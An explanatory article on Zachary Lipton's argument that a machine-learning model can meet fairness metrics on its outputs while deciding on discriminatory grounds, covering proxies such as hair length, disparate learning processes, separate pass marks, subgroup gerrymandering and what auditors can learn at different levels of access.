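# Can a model be fair in its outputs yet unfair in its reasoning? Lipton's argument and the replies to it

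## What did Lipton argue?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of machine-learning research that studies whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or bail, treat social groups acceptably. Most of this research looks at results, such as how many women and how many men a model approves and how often it errs about each group. A neighbouring field, called interpretability or explainable AI, studies how models arrive at those results. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has written critically about both fields. His work contains most of the argument that a model can treat groups equally by the usual measures and still decide on grounds that would amount to discrimination if a person used them, which connects the two fields.

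Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, illustrate the problem with two loan applicants who match in everything except their group. Both get the loan. The explanations of the two approvals differ, though: debt weighs more heavily against one applicant, and income counts for more in favour of the other. Some invented numbers show what this could mean inside a model. Say each applicant has 8 units of income and 4 of debt, and the pass mark is 50. For the first group the model adds 10 points per unit of income and subtracts 3 per unit of debt, which makes 68. For the second group it adds 9 and subtracts 5, which makes 52. Both pass. Give each applicant one more unit of debt and the scores become 65 and 47, so the second applicant loses the loan. The model treated the two differently all along, but the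 difference had not yet cost anybody anything. (Among thousands of applicants it would normally show up somewhere in the totals, unless something else offset it.)

### The basic notions

A supervised model is a rule that a learning algorithm extracts from past cases. In lending, each case pairs what the lender knew about a borrower (features such as income, debts and years at the same address) with the true result, which is whether the borrower repaid. The algorithm searches for a rule that closely reproduces the known results, and the lender then applies that rule to new applicants, whose results are not yet known. The model's output is a score, or a yes or no if someone has set a pass mark. The model's decision procedure is the computation that leads from an applicant's data to the output, and writers who discuss a model's "reasoning" in this context usually mean only this procedure.

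A protected attribute is a characteristic that law or morality forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan list race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth among the categories that United States law recognises. A lender can delete such an attribute from the data, but other features serve as proxies, meaning that they carry information about the attribute without being protected themselves. The textbook's example is visiting pinterest.com, which at the time of writing was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such clue reveals almost nothing about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many, and together they can identify it with fair accuracy. If a model relied on sex before the deletion, retraining it without that column tends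 to produce much the same function, because the model uses the proxies instead.

A fairness metric is a number that measures how far groups are from equality in some respect. Write A for a person's group, Y for the true result (1 if the person repays) and Ŷ for the model's output (1 for approval). Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 50 from group B. Both rates are 40 per cent, so demographic parity holds.

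Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people who have the same true result:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of the good payers in each group (40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B) and 20 per cent of the defaulters in each group (10 of 50 in group A and 6 of 30 in group B). Its decisions then satisfy equalised odds.

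The true positive rate is the share of good payers who get approval, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters who get it. The lender in the second example approves 50 per cent of group a and 44 per cent of group b overall, so it fails demographic parity. The textbook proves that demographic parity and equal true and false positive rates cannot hold together when the groups repay at different rates and the output carries any information about repayment. So Popoola and Sheppard, whose own survey reports the impossibility results, go slightly too far when they write that a model can meet every standard criterion in its outputs while being "profoundly unfair" in its reasoning. The argument only requires a model that meets the metric its owner has chosen.

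Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, distinguish outcome fairness from procedural fairness. Outcome fairness, which they call distributive fairness, concerns the decisions people receive. Procedural fairness concerns the process that leads to those decisions, and in machine learning it has come to mean that a model should judge similar people from different groups in a similar way. Popoola and Sheppard trace the idea to the social psychologists Thibaut and Walker and the political philosopher John Rawls. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the two kinds of fairness did not always go together. When the researchers pushed models towards equal approval rates on biased data, the models developed decision procedures that offset the bias by favouring the disadvantaged group.

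### What a metric leaves out

Around 2016, researchers regularly described their models as "interpretable" without defining the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Lipton (2016) asked what people want when they ask for an interpretation. Someone who wanted only correct predictions would need only an accurate model, so the wish for an interpretation "presupposes that predictions alone do not suffice". One of Lipton's examples is a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, although nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a quantity for a computer to maximise. Another is a model that allocates police officers, which a city might trust to predict accurately but not to respect the law.

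Lipton revised the paper in 2017 and published a further version in 2018 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. By then the inference had become more cautious. In the 2018 text of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton wrote that the desire for an interpretation "suggests that sometimes" predictions and the metrics calculated on them do not suffice to characterise a model. The caution is justified because people can want an explanation out of unease with machines, and Lipton concedes that a person may feel better about a model they understand even if the understanding serves no purpose. The demand for more than metrics is therefore a reason to look for something the metrics miss, but it does not prove that they miss anything.

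In a passage on fair and ethical decisions, added in the revised versions, Lipton asks how anyone can be sure that predictions, such as those of who will reoffend, do not discriminate by race. Lipton answers that conventional metrics such as accuracy or AUC "offer little assurance" of acceptable behaviour. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the output matches the true result. AUC is the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate as the pass mark moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two good payers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two defaulters score 0.6 and 0.2, the good payer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Lipton is plainly right here, because neither calculation takes account of which group a person belongs to. A lender whose errors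 all fall on one group can have the same accuracy as a lender whose errors fall evenly.

The 2018 version adds the sentence that the rest of the argument depends on most: "In societal contexts, the reasons for a decision often matter." Lipton's first example is homicide, where killing intentionally is murder and killing unintentionally is manslaughter, although the victim dies either way. The second is hiring, where the legality of a decision depends partly on whether it was based, directly or indirectly, on race. The hiring example applies better to models. Murder requires intention, which a model doesn't have in any ordinary sense, and Lipton remarks in the same passage that predictive models of the day cannot reason at all. But a model's decision can rest on the same ground as a prejudiced employer's, meaning a feature or combination of features that makes the difference between yes and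 no.

### Transparency and explanation after the fact

If metrics don't show why a model made a decision, the natural remedy is to look inside the model or ask for an explanation. Much of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is about how little such a request means until someone specifies what they want. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, an account of a decision produced after it is made.

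A model can be transparent as a whole, in its parts, or in the algorithm that trained it. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. In 2016 Lipton guessed that most people could do this with a linear model (a weighted sum of features) that has 20 parameters, and that few would claim they could with a thousand. By this standard a very deep decision tree is as opaque as a neural network. The lending rule with its two weights per group is simulatable, and anybody who reads it can spot the discrimination. If the rule used a postcode instead of the group, the arithmetic would be just as easy to follow, but a reader would still have to find out whether the postcode stood in for race.

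A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree collects all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns against relying too readily on these meanings, because they can depend on which other features the model includes. The weight that connects vaccination with the risk of flu, for example, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the weight on an innocent-looking feature in a lending model may include the effect of an attribute that somebody removed. Finally, algorithmic transparency means that mathematicians understand the training method. They can prove, for example, that training a linear model converges on a single solution, but they have no such general guarantee for deep networks. Even a training method with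 such guarantees will still produce a discriminatory model from discriminatory data.

Post hoc explanations include written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, lists of similar past cases, and maps of the pixels that most affected a classification. Lipton grants that they have an advantage, since developers can keep an opaque model and its accuracy, and explain its decisions afterwards. But different processes may produce the explanation and the decision. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and another, trained to imitate human players' explanations, writes the commentary. The second model could therefore produce plausible comments that had little to do with why the first model moved as it did. Lipton complained in 2018 that researchers discussed the form of such explanations and "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking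 people which ones they preferred.

Asking people what they prefer is also risky because developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton points out that humans already do this. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" when, according to several journalists and social scientists, these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton's source is a 2014 newspaper article by the political scientist Yascha Mounk about Asian American applicants to Harvard. In the passage that Wei reproduces in *Harvard's discrimination against Asian Americans*, Mounk reports that more than half of Harvard's applicants with exceptionally high test scores in 2008 were Asian, compared with 17 per cent of the entering class, and that defenders of the university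 attributed the gap to such qualities.

The example is contested. The University of Maryland's *Does Harvard Really Discriminate Against Asian American Students?*, an opinion article, attributes Asian Americans' lower admission rate to the advantages Harvard gives recruited athletes and the children of alumni. Among applicants without these or similar connections, Asian Americans got in at a slightly higher rate than white applicants. Whichever reading is correct, the case illustrates only the danger of plausible explanations. It does not show equal outcomes hiding a discriminatory procedure, because suspicion of Harvard began with unequal numbers.

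Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, argues that researchers propose interpretability techniques without asking what they are for: "we fail to ask what end the proposed interpretability serves". The title quotes an imaginary researcher who works with hospitals and insists that doctors will not accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton grants that this may be true, but says hardly anyone has asked the doctors what they want or whether the proposed technique provides it. If the public demands that whatever decides on loans should understand what a loan is, no explanation technique can make a supervised model meet that demand, because the model has no such understanding. Lipton notes that even a linear model fails to tell essential correlations from spurious ones and has no grasp of human notions of fairness.

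Lipton also rejects the case against interpretability research. Sceptics usually argue that society trusts human decision-makers, whose brains nobody can inspect, and so should not ask more of machines. Lipton replies that none of these sceptics follows this principle, since they all ask other people to explain their actions. In Lipton's view, the sceptics and their opponents both argue about interpretability without defining it. A linear model, for example, is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but not in the sense that it explains what in the world its predictions depend on. Humans are nearly the reverse, since they are not simple but can explain what their decisions depend on.

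Lipton has remained just as critical since. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, *Fairness & Interpretability in Machine Learning and the Dangers of Solutionism*, he refers to "so-called fair and interpretable algorithms", doubts how far they reduce social harm, and asks when machine learning should be ruled out altogether. Lipton and Chai's 2023 lecture slides, *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, describe the subject as a "waste-basket taxon", the biologists' term for a group that holds whatever fits nowhere else.

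### The argument, step by step

None of these texts contains the sentence "fair outcomes are insufficient evidence of fair procedures". The passages on metrics mention accuracy and AUC and do not discuss demographic parity or equalised odds. (Lipton takes up fairness metrics elsewhere, in an experiment in which a hiring model uses hair length as a proxy for sex and in an essay with the philosopher Sina Fazelpour.) What follows is therefore a reconstruction, built from Lipton's remarks and extended to fairness metrics:

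1. Whether a decision discriminates depends partly on its grounds.
2. Analysts compute fairness metrics from outputs, group membership and true results.
3. Different grounds can give the same values of these metrics.
4. So good values do not establish that a model decides on acceptable grounds.
5. Nor does an explanation establish this merely because somebody calls it an explanation.

Extending the argument from accuracy to fairness metrics needs some defence, because fairness metrics take account of the group, and accuracy was so uninformative because it did not. Lipton even suggests that richer performance metrics could close some of the gap between what people want and what models optimise, but makes an exception for fairness because people struggle to say precisely what success would be. Including the group in the calculation also provides no information about how the model reached its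 outputs.

Premise 1, that grounds matter at all, is the most disputed step, and the dispute is moral and legal. Anyone who thinks a procedure wrongs nobody as long as its outcomes are fair will reject it. American law supports both sides to a degree, since it recognizes both disparate treatment, which means deciding because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means an unjustified unequal effect, whatever the reason. The word "partly" in premise 1 leaves room for both.

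Premise 2 is true of the usual fairness metrics by definition. Hardt and colleagues call these metrics oblivious because they depend only on the joint distribution of result, group and output, and not on the features or the form of the model. Premise 2 is not true of every fairness measure. Individual fairness criteria require similar people to receive similar outputs, so they also depend on people's features. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, tries to measure the procedure itself. Its method pairs people from one group with their closest counterparts in the other, computes how much each feature contributed to the output for each person, and tests whether these feature attributions differ between the groups. A value near 1 means that the model appears to treat the two groups alike. Premise 2 does not apply to this metric, but the metric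 relies on post hoc explanations, so it is reliable only to the extent that the attributions are faithful to the model.

Premise 3, that different grounds can give the same values, is a mathematical claim. In a simple example from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, a company hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Its hiring satisfies demographic parity but would probably fail equalised odds once the company knew who had turned out well, so a second metric can reveal what the first misses. Hardt and colleagues proved that adding metrics has a limit by constructing two situations, retold here for a lender, in which every oblivious measure gives identical values.

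Group A and result Y each take the value +1 or −1, and half the applicants are in each group. In the first situation, members of group +1 repay with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 88 per cent, and members of group −1 with probability 12 per cent. The lender has a financial record X, equal to Y plus random noise. Among people with the same result, only the noise varies, so a score equal to X satisfies equalised odds without using the group.

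In the second situation repayment depends on income Z alone, and incomes differ between the groups so that Z is distributed exactly as X + A was in the first. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is now Z − A, so the lender must subtract one from the income of each applicant in group +1 and add one for each applicant in group −1. Score, group and result have the same joint distribution in both situations, so no metric built from them can distinguish a lender who ignores group membership from one who openly adjusts for it. Hardt and colleagues call the adjustment "corrective discrimination". Whether or not one approves of it, it is a different ground for the lender's decisions. They add that even data on all the features would not reveal the difference without assumptions about what the features mean or what causes what.

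Given premises 1 to 3, the conclusion follows if "establish" means "prove". Good values may still be evidence, because the theorem shows only that these metrics cannot distinguish some pairs of procedures, not how often such pairs occur in practice. The theorem also does not cover other kinds of test, such as changing one feature of an application and recording whether the output changes. Defenders of behavioural testing can accept the whole reconstruction and reply that no sensible person would rely on approval rates alone.

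The remark about explanations (premise 5) is hard to reject as it stands, since it requires only that claims about a model be supported. Lipton says that a claim of transparency can be demonstrated on the model directly, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. Popoola and Sheppard defend the much stronger claim that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness, because this requires settling a causal question, which observational data cannot do without causal assumptions. Lipton's texts leave open the possibility that a post hoc explanation, properly checked against the model, could show on what grounds a loan was refused.

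## How can equal outcomes come from a discriminatory rule?

Hardt and colleagues' two lending situations prove premise 3, that different grounds can give the same values of a metric. But the situations are mathematical constructions, and the lender who adjusts for group membership does so on purpose. A common way of training models for fairness can produce a similar mismatch without anyone intending it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) demonstrated this in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, using simulated job applicants and a graduate school's records.

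Lipton and his coauthors examined training methods called disparate learning processes, which try to achieve both demographic parity, which they call impact parity, and treatment parity. Treatment parity means that the model does not receive the protected attribute as an input when it decides. Deleting the attribute is enough for treatment parity but usually not for demographic parity, because the groups still differ in other features. A disparate learning process therefore uses the protected attribute during training only. It learns from the features x, past results y and protected attribute z of many people, and produces a rule that depends on x alone. Some of these methods alter the training data beforehand, and others add a penalty or constraint that pushes the groups' approval rates closer together. They appeal to developers because the finished model does not receive anyone's sex or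 race, and so seems unable to discriminate by it.

### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women, and used 70 per cent for training and the rest for testing. Each applicant has two features, years of work experience and length of hair. Women average 5 years of experience and men 11. On a scale from 0 to 35, women's hair averages 17.5 and men's about 8. (The formulas as printed appear to give the longer-haired group more experience, which contradicts the paper's prose. The figures here follow the prose.) In the simulated past, the employer looked only at experience:

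P(hired) = 1 / (1 + e^(25.5 − 2.5 × years))

An applicant with 10.2 years of work experience had an even chance of being hired, and the chance changed steeply around that point. It was about 5 per cent at 9 years and about 99 per cent at 12. These formulas imply that the employer hired roughly 15 per cent of women and 54 per cent of men, although it considered neither sex nor hair length in its decisions.

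A model trained on this history in the ordinary way hires by experience and reproduces the gap. Lipton and colleagues then applied a disparate learning process published by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-workers, which limits the correlation between the model's scores and sex. The resulting model hired men and women in the test set at nearly equal rates, with the women's rate about 1.05 times the men's.

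The new rule achieved this by rewarding long hair. Men had six more years of experience on average, and hair length was the only other feature that could offset the gap. In an invented rule of the same kind, an applicant's score is years of experience plus 0.6 times hair length, and the pass mark is 18. Women then average 5 + 10.5 = 15.5 points and men 11 + 4.7 = 15.7, and about 35 per cent of each group pass. But a woman with 12 years of experience and a hair length of 5 scores only 15, and loses a job she would almost certainly have got before. A man with 9 years and a hair length of 16 scores 18.6, and gets a job he would almost certainly have missed. In the experiment, the trained rule likewise rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience whom the old practice would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whom the old practice would have rejected.

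Other rules would equalise the rates just as well. The employer could hold a lottery that gives everyone a 35 per cent chance. Or it could ignore hair and require 6.5 years of experience from women and 12.5 from men, which would admit about 37 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men. Demographic parity cannot distinguish between the three rules, although one selects partly by hair, one by experience relative to others of the same sex, and one by chance.

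Lipton and colleagues call the hair rule discriminatory, even though it raises the number of women hired, because it favors some women over others for a reason unrelated to the job. They call this within-class discrimination. Hair length affects the score only because it indicates sex, so the rule disadvantages applicants whose hair is typical of men, whether they are men or women. They concede that employers would not usually knowingly include hair length in a hiring model, but the effect of the training method is much easier to see with two features than with a hundred.

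### The admissions experiment

For a more realistic test, Lipton and colleagues used the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university over 11 years. The records included each applicant's country of origin, fields of interest, test scores and sex, and whether faculty reviewers had judged the applicant to be above the bar. Men and women had been admitted at rates within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers created a gap by changing 25 per cent of the reviewers' approvals of women to rejections, to imitate a history of prejudice.

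They trained one model on the altered records without any fairness constraint and a second with the disparate learning process, then tested both on the half of the records they had set aside. A third model predicted each applicant's sex from the other features only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, but even this weak signal affected decisions. Applicants near the pass mark tended to gain a place if their other features suggested a woman and to lose one if they suggested a man. The constrained model rejected 43 people whom the unconstrained model had admitted. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of the male applicants.

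The researchers measured parity by dividing the women's admission rate by the men's, so 100 per cent means equal rates. The unconstrained model reached 71.4 per cent. At that ratio, if it admitted half the men, it would admit 35.7 per cent of the women. The disparate learning process raised the ratio to 77.6 per cent but could raise it no higher. A simple alternative, setting separate pass marks for men and women, reached 78.3 per cent with the same accuracy. Separate pass marks could bring the ratio to about 100 per cent with a further loss of less than 1 per cent in accuracy.

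This is weaker evidence for premise 3 than the hiring example, because a ratio of 77.6 per cent is not equality. It does show that a metric can improve while the model begins to reject some of the people the correction should help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) later said that the model in this experiment "achieves overall demographic parity", which overstates the original result. The same research team also tested five public datasets, with mixed results. Only one model, which predicted whether a bank's customers would respond to marketing, reached parity under the disparate learning process, with a ratio of 102 per cent between married and unmarried customers. The ratios for the others ranged from 29 to 85 per cent.

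Fazelpour and Lipton add a consequence that the ratios do not measure. A model that is not allowed to use sex can instead favour applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The correction then disadvantages women who apply to work in machine learning, where women are scarcest. If future applicants notice, the model also gives women a reason to avoid the field.

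### Rewriting a rule so that it never asks for sex

In the hair and admissions examples, the other features reveal sex only imperfectly. When they reveal it completely, treatment parity stops being a restriction at all. Suppose that some computation g recovers the protected attribute from the other features, so that z = g(x). Then Lipton and colleagues point out that any rule f(x, z) can be replaced by another:

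f̃(x) = f(x, g(x))

The new rule gives every applicant the same output as the old one, but takes only x as its input. For example, suppose the lender who weighs income and debt differently for each of two groups finds that everyone in the second group, and nobody in the first, lives in a postcode that begins with 7. The lender can then delete the group column and write "if the postcode begins with 7, use the second set of weights" without changing any applicant's score. Lipton and colleagues argue that the rewritten rule should be no less suspect than the original. It is hard to see why it should be judged differently, since the lender has changed only where the model gets its information about an applicant's group.

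Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, built such a rewriting into neural networks that classify photographs of faces. A network of this type first converts the photograph into a list of numbers, and its last layer, or head, adds these up with weights to produce a score. The researchers trained a network with two heads. One head, f, performed the task, such as recognising whether a person was smiling, and the other, g, predicted a protected attribute such as sex. They then combined the two:

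F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

and chose the constants a₁ and a₂ to bring the groups' rates together. A sum of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the researchers could merge the two heads into one. The finished network has the same structure as an ordinary one and takes the same photograph as its only input. Nobody could tell from its inputs or its layout that its makers had deliberately included a correction for sex.

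Lipton and colleagues admit that other features are unlikely to encode sex completely in practice. But partial encoding is common, and a disparate learning process depends on it. If the features carried no information about sex, any rule based on them would select men and women at equal rates, and there would be nothing to correct. The method also gives developers a reason to collect features that predict sex but not performance, because such features make parity easier to achieve.

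Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved a version of the argument for partial redundancy. They asked which predictor has the smallest average squared error among all those that satisfy demographic parity without receiving the protected attribute. For two groups, and under mild technical assumptions, the answer depends on an applicant's features only through two quantities. One is the result that an ordinary predictor would expect. The other is proportional to

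P(group 1 | x) / p₁ − P(group 2 | x) / p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. If the groups are equally large and an applicant's features make membership of group 1 80 per cent likely, this quantity is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2. If the features reveal nothing about the group, it is 0. Two applicants with the same expected result can therefore receive different scores because one of them seems likelier to belong to group 1. Divol and Gaucher also show that in general the best predictor does not preserve order, so an applicant with better prospects can end up below one with worse prospects, as the short-haired women did.

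The theorem describes an ideal predictor, which a model trained on limited data may not match. But a better training method would not stop the model relying on group membership, because the ideal predictor relies on it too. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) extended the result to predictors that only reduce the gap between groups. Their solution adjusts the predictions for all applicants except those whose features reveal nothing about their group. They also found that a cruder approach, which estimates each person's group and then applies that group's correction, generally fails to equalise the predictions.

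### Separate pass marks

Lipton and colleagues therefore conclude that, legal considerations aside, a decision-maker who wants equal rates would do better to use the protected attribute openly and set a separate pass mark for each group.

Their proof starts from the most accurate unconstrained rule, which approves everyone whose probability of a good result is at least 50 per cent. Narrowing a gap in approval rates means changing some of these decisions, and some changes reduce accuracy more than others. Approving an applicant with a 55 per cent chance of a good result is correct 55 per cent of the time and rejecting them is correct 45 per cent of the time, so rejecting them loses 0.10 correct decisions on average. Rejecting someone with a 90 per cent chance loses 0.80. The most accurate way to close the gap is therefore to reject approved members of the advantaged group and approve rejected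 members of the disadvantaged group, starting in each case with those closest to 50 per cent. This amounts to setting a separate pass mark for each group. Any rule that approves the same share of each group but picks different people, as the hair rule does, is less accurate.

They claim that separate pass marks have other advantages besides accuracy. Within each sex, the more promising applicant always ranks higher. The decision-maker can also guarantee that no member of the disadvantaged group loses by the change. In the hiring example, the employer could ask men for 10.5 years of experience and women for 4.5. That would hire just over half of each group, and hardly any woman would lose a job that the old practice would have given her. It would mean hiring far more people than before, so if the number of posts is fixed, some men must lose theirs. Policymakers can also understand and debate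 two pass marks more easily than the strength of a penalty inside a training algorithm.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had already explained why ignoring group membership can produce bad decisions. It describes a hypothetical minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An organisation that is unaware of this and recruits from finance may hire equal shares of both groups and still pick the wrong members of the minority.

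One objection is that separate pass marks are themselves unequal treatment. If the mark is 6.5 years for women and 12.5 for men, a man with 12 years of experience fails while a woman with 7 passes, only because he is a man. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings people may view such a policy as "itself a form of discrimination", and they leave open when it is justified, which is a separate question from whether it is legal. They also note that their proof assumes complete knowledge of how features and results are distributed, which no employer has.

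The objection does not justify disparate learning processes, because someone who believes that an employer should never favour applicants for their sex has the same reason to reject a rule that favours them for seeming to be of that sex. The hair rule is worse in one respect, since it also penalises women without typically female hair. The comparison with separate pass marks is therefore persuasive to anyone who has already decided to equalise rates, but it cannot show that equalising them was right.

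### Biases that cancel out

The hair rule equalises rates with the help of a proxy. A rule can also use protected attributes openly and still produce equal totals, if it is biased in opposite directions in different parts of the population. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. In their example, a model approves a person only if that person is a Black man or a white woman. With 100 applicants in each combination, the approvals are:

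| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The model approves 50 per cent of applicants in each group, whether Black, white, male or female. An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds demographic parity for each, although the model bases its decisions only on race and sex. If half the people in each combination of race and sex would repay a loan, the model also satisfies equalised odds for each attribute, because it approves half of those who would repay and half of those who would default within each race and each sex.

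Nobody is likely to train a model that extreme. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues looked for milder cases in four datasets, on violent crime in American communities, law students' bar exams, school performance and income. They trained models to have equal false positive rates across the groups defined by each protected attribute on its own, then searched for subgroups, defined by several attributes together, whose rates differed from the overall rate. They measured the problem by multiplying a subgroup's share of the data by the difference in rates, so a 26-percentage-point difference for a tenth of the data counts as 0.026.

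On three of the four datasets, models trained for fairness on single attributes did much worse by this measure than models trained for subgroup fairness. On the fourth, the law school data, training for fairness on single attributes also produced subgroup fairness. Correcting the problem can reduce accuracy. On the crime data, training for subgroup fairness reduced the worst measured unfairness from 0.026, its level without any fairness constraint, to less than 0.005, but the error rate rose from 12 to 16 per cent.

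Popoola and Sheppard's experiments show that biases hidden by totals can arise in ordinary training, without anyone designing them. But the four datasets don't show that such subgroup violations are pervasive, as the researchers claim. On the school data, the best model trained on single attributes left an unfairness of only 0.002, equivalent to a 2-point difference for a tenth of the pupils. On the other three, reducing unfairness on single attributes also reduced it for subgroups, though by less than training on the subgroups directly. The researchers also measured everything on the training data, so the figures don't show how the models would treat new people.

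### What finer comparisons reveal

A defender of output-based evidence can accept every example so far and still reply that a competent auditor could detect the problem in each one from the outputs. An auditor can identify the gerrymandered model by reading the four inner cells of the table above. The hair rule is nearly as easy to detect, because among women with 12 years of experience, only those with long hair get jobs. On this view, the examples refute only coarse metrics, which average over everyone of one sex or one race, and not other evidence from outputs.

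The reply is correct about these examples, since the criteria that reveal the problem do use outputs. Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness precisely. A function d measures how different two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their chances of approval may differ by at most d. If two women with equal experience differ only in their hair, d should be 0, so they must have the same chance of the job. But the hair rule can give one a chance of 1 and the other a chance of 0. Kearns and colleagues require equal rates in a very large number of subgroups.

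An auditor cannot demand equal error rates for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Someone must therefore decide beforehand which subgroups count. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, and Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a mistreated subgroup is, in the worst case, as computationally hard as some learning problems that probably have no efficient solution. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms can often find such subgroups, but a mistreated subgroup may still exist when they find none.

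The choice of attributes matters even more, because the subgroups in this method are combinations of protected attributes, and hair length is not one. An audit of the hiring rule by sex, or by sex combined with race and age, could find equal rates in every group and miss the short-haired women. Fazelpour and Lipton make a similar point about an employer whose appraisals depend on height or weight, which fairness metrics miss because they compare only the groups someone has specified. The similarity criterion detects the hair rule only if someone has first declared hair irrelevant to the job. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply such judgements, and they describe obtaining the similarity measure as one of the most challenging parts of their proposal.

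An auditor can therefore detect both kinds of rule from more detailed evidence about outputs, if they record the right features and know which ones should matter. This is easier if the auditor can also submit invented applications, because two that differ only in hair length can be enough.

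## Can testing a model's behaviour show how it decides?

How much an auditor can learn about why a model decides as it does depends on their access. Some auditors see only summary rates, such as the share of each group that a lender approved. Others have the full joint distribution of outputs, groups and true results, from which they can calculate every metric that Hardt and colleagues call oblivious. Auditors who can query the model freely can also invent applicants and record its answer to each. Some may also be able to inspect the internals, the code or weights that turn an application into an answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of leading AI companies, calls access by querying "black-box" and access to the internals "white-box".

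### Three rules for the same loans

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, and 40 people in each group have an income of at least 50 (in thousands a year). The lender could choose among them by any of these invented rules:

1. The plain rule approves anyone with an income of at least 50.
2. The split rule applies that income test to group A, but approves members of group B if they have spent at least five years in their job.
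3. The lookup rule looks up the applicant's group and then applies the same income test to both groups.

It so happens that the members of group B with five years in the job are exactly those whose income reaches 50, so all three rules approve the same 80 people. For comparison, a careless lender might use a lottery rule, which applies the income test to group A and approves 40 members of group B at random. Which of these rules an auditor can tell from the plain rule depends on their access:

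| Access | Lottery rule | Split rule | Lookup rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary approval rates | no | no | no |
| Joint distribution of outputs, groups and results | yes | no | no |
| Free querying | yes | yes | no |
| Inspection of the internals | yes | yes | yes |

All four rules approve 40 per cent of each group, so an auditor can't tell them apart by their approval rates. Suppose that 36 of the 40 higher earners in each group would repay, as would 12 of the other 60. Then 36 of the 40 approved members of group B repay under the plain rule, but only about 19 do under the lottery rule, and an auditor who knows who repaid will notice the difference.

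The same auditor cannot tell the plain rule from the split rule. Adding everyone's income and years in the job to the records would not help, because the two tests give the same answer for every group B applicant in them. But the auditor could tell the rules apart by testing an invented member of group B with an income of 60 and two years in the job. The plain rule approves this person and the split rule does not.

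The perfect coincidence is artificial. If three members of group B had had a high income but a short time in the job, the split rule would have rejected them, and the rejections would appear in the records. But when two features are closely related, few such people apply, and an auditor may have too few cases to rule out other reasons for the rejections.

### What complete records leave open

Hardt and colleagues show a deeper limit of behavioural testing by constructing two lending situations in which score, group and result have the same joint distribution. The situations apply both to lenders who satisfy equalised odds, as described earlier, and to lenders who only want the most accurate score.

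Suppose that the groups repay at different rates and that a financial record X reflects whether a person repays. The most accurate score is then X + A, where A is +1 for members of the group that repays more often and −1 for everyone else. Two applicants from different groups with identical records receive scores two points apart, which Hardt and colleagues say looks like "profiling". Suppose instead that repayment depends only on income Z, and that one group has higher incomes. The most accurate score is then Z, and applicants with equal incomes receive equal scores. Hardt and colleagues say this does not seem directly discriminatory.

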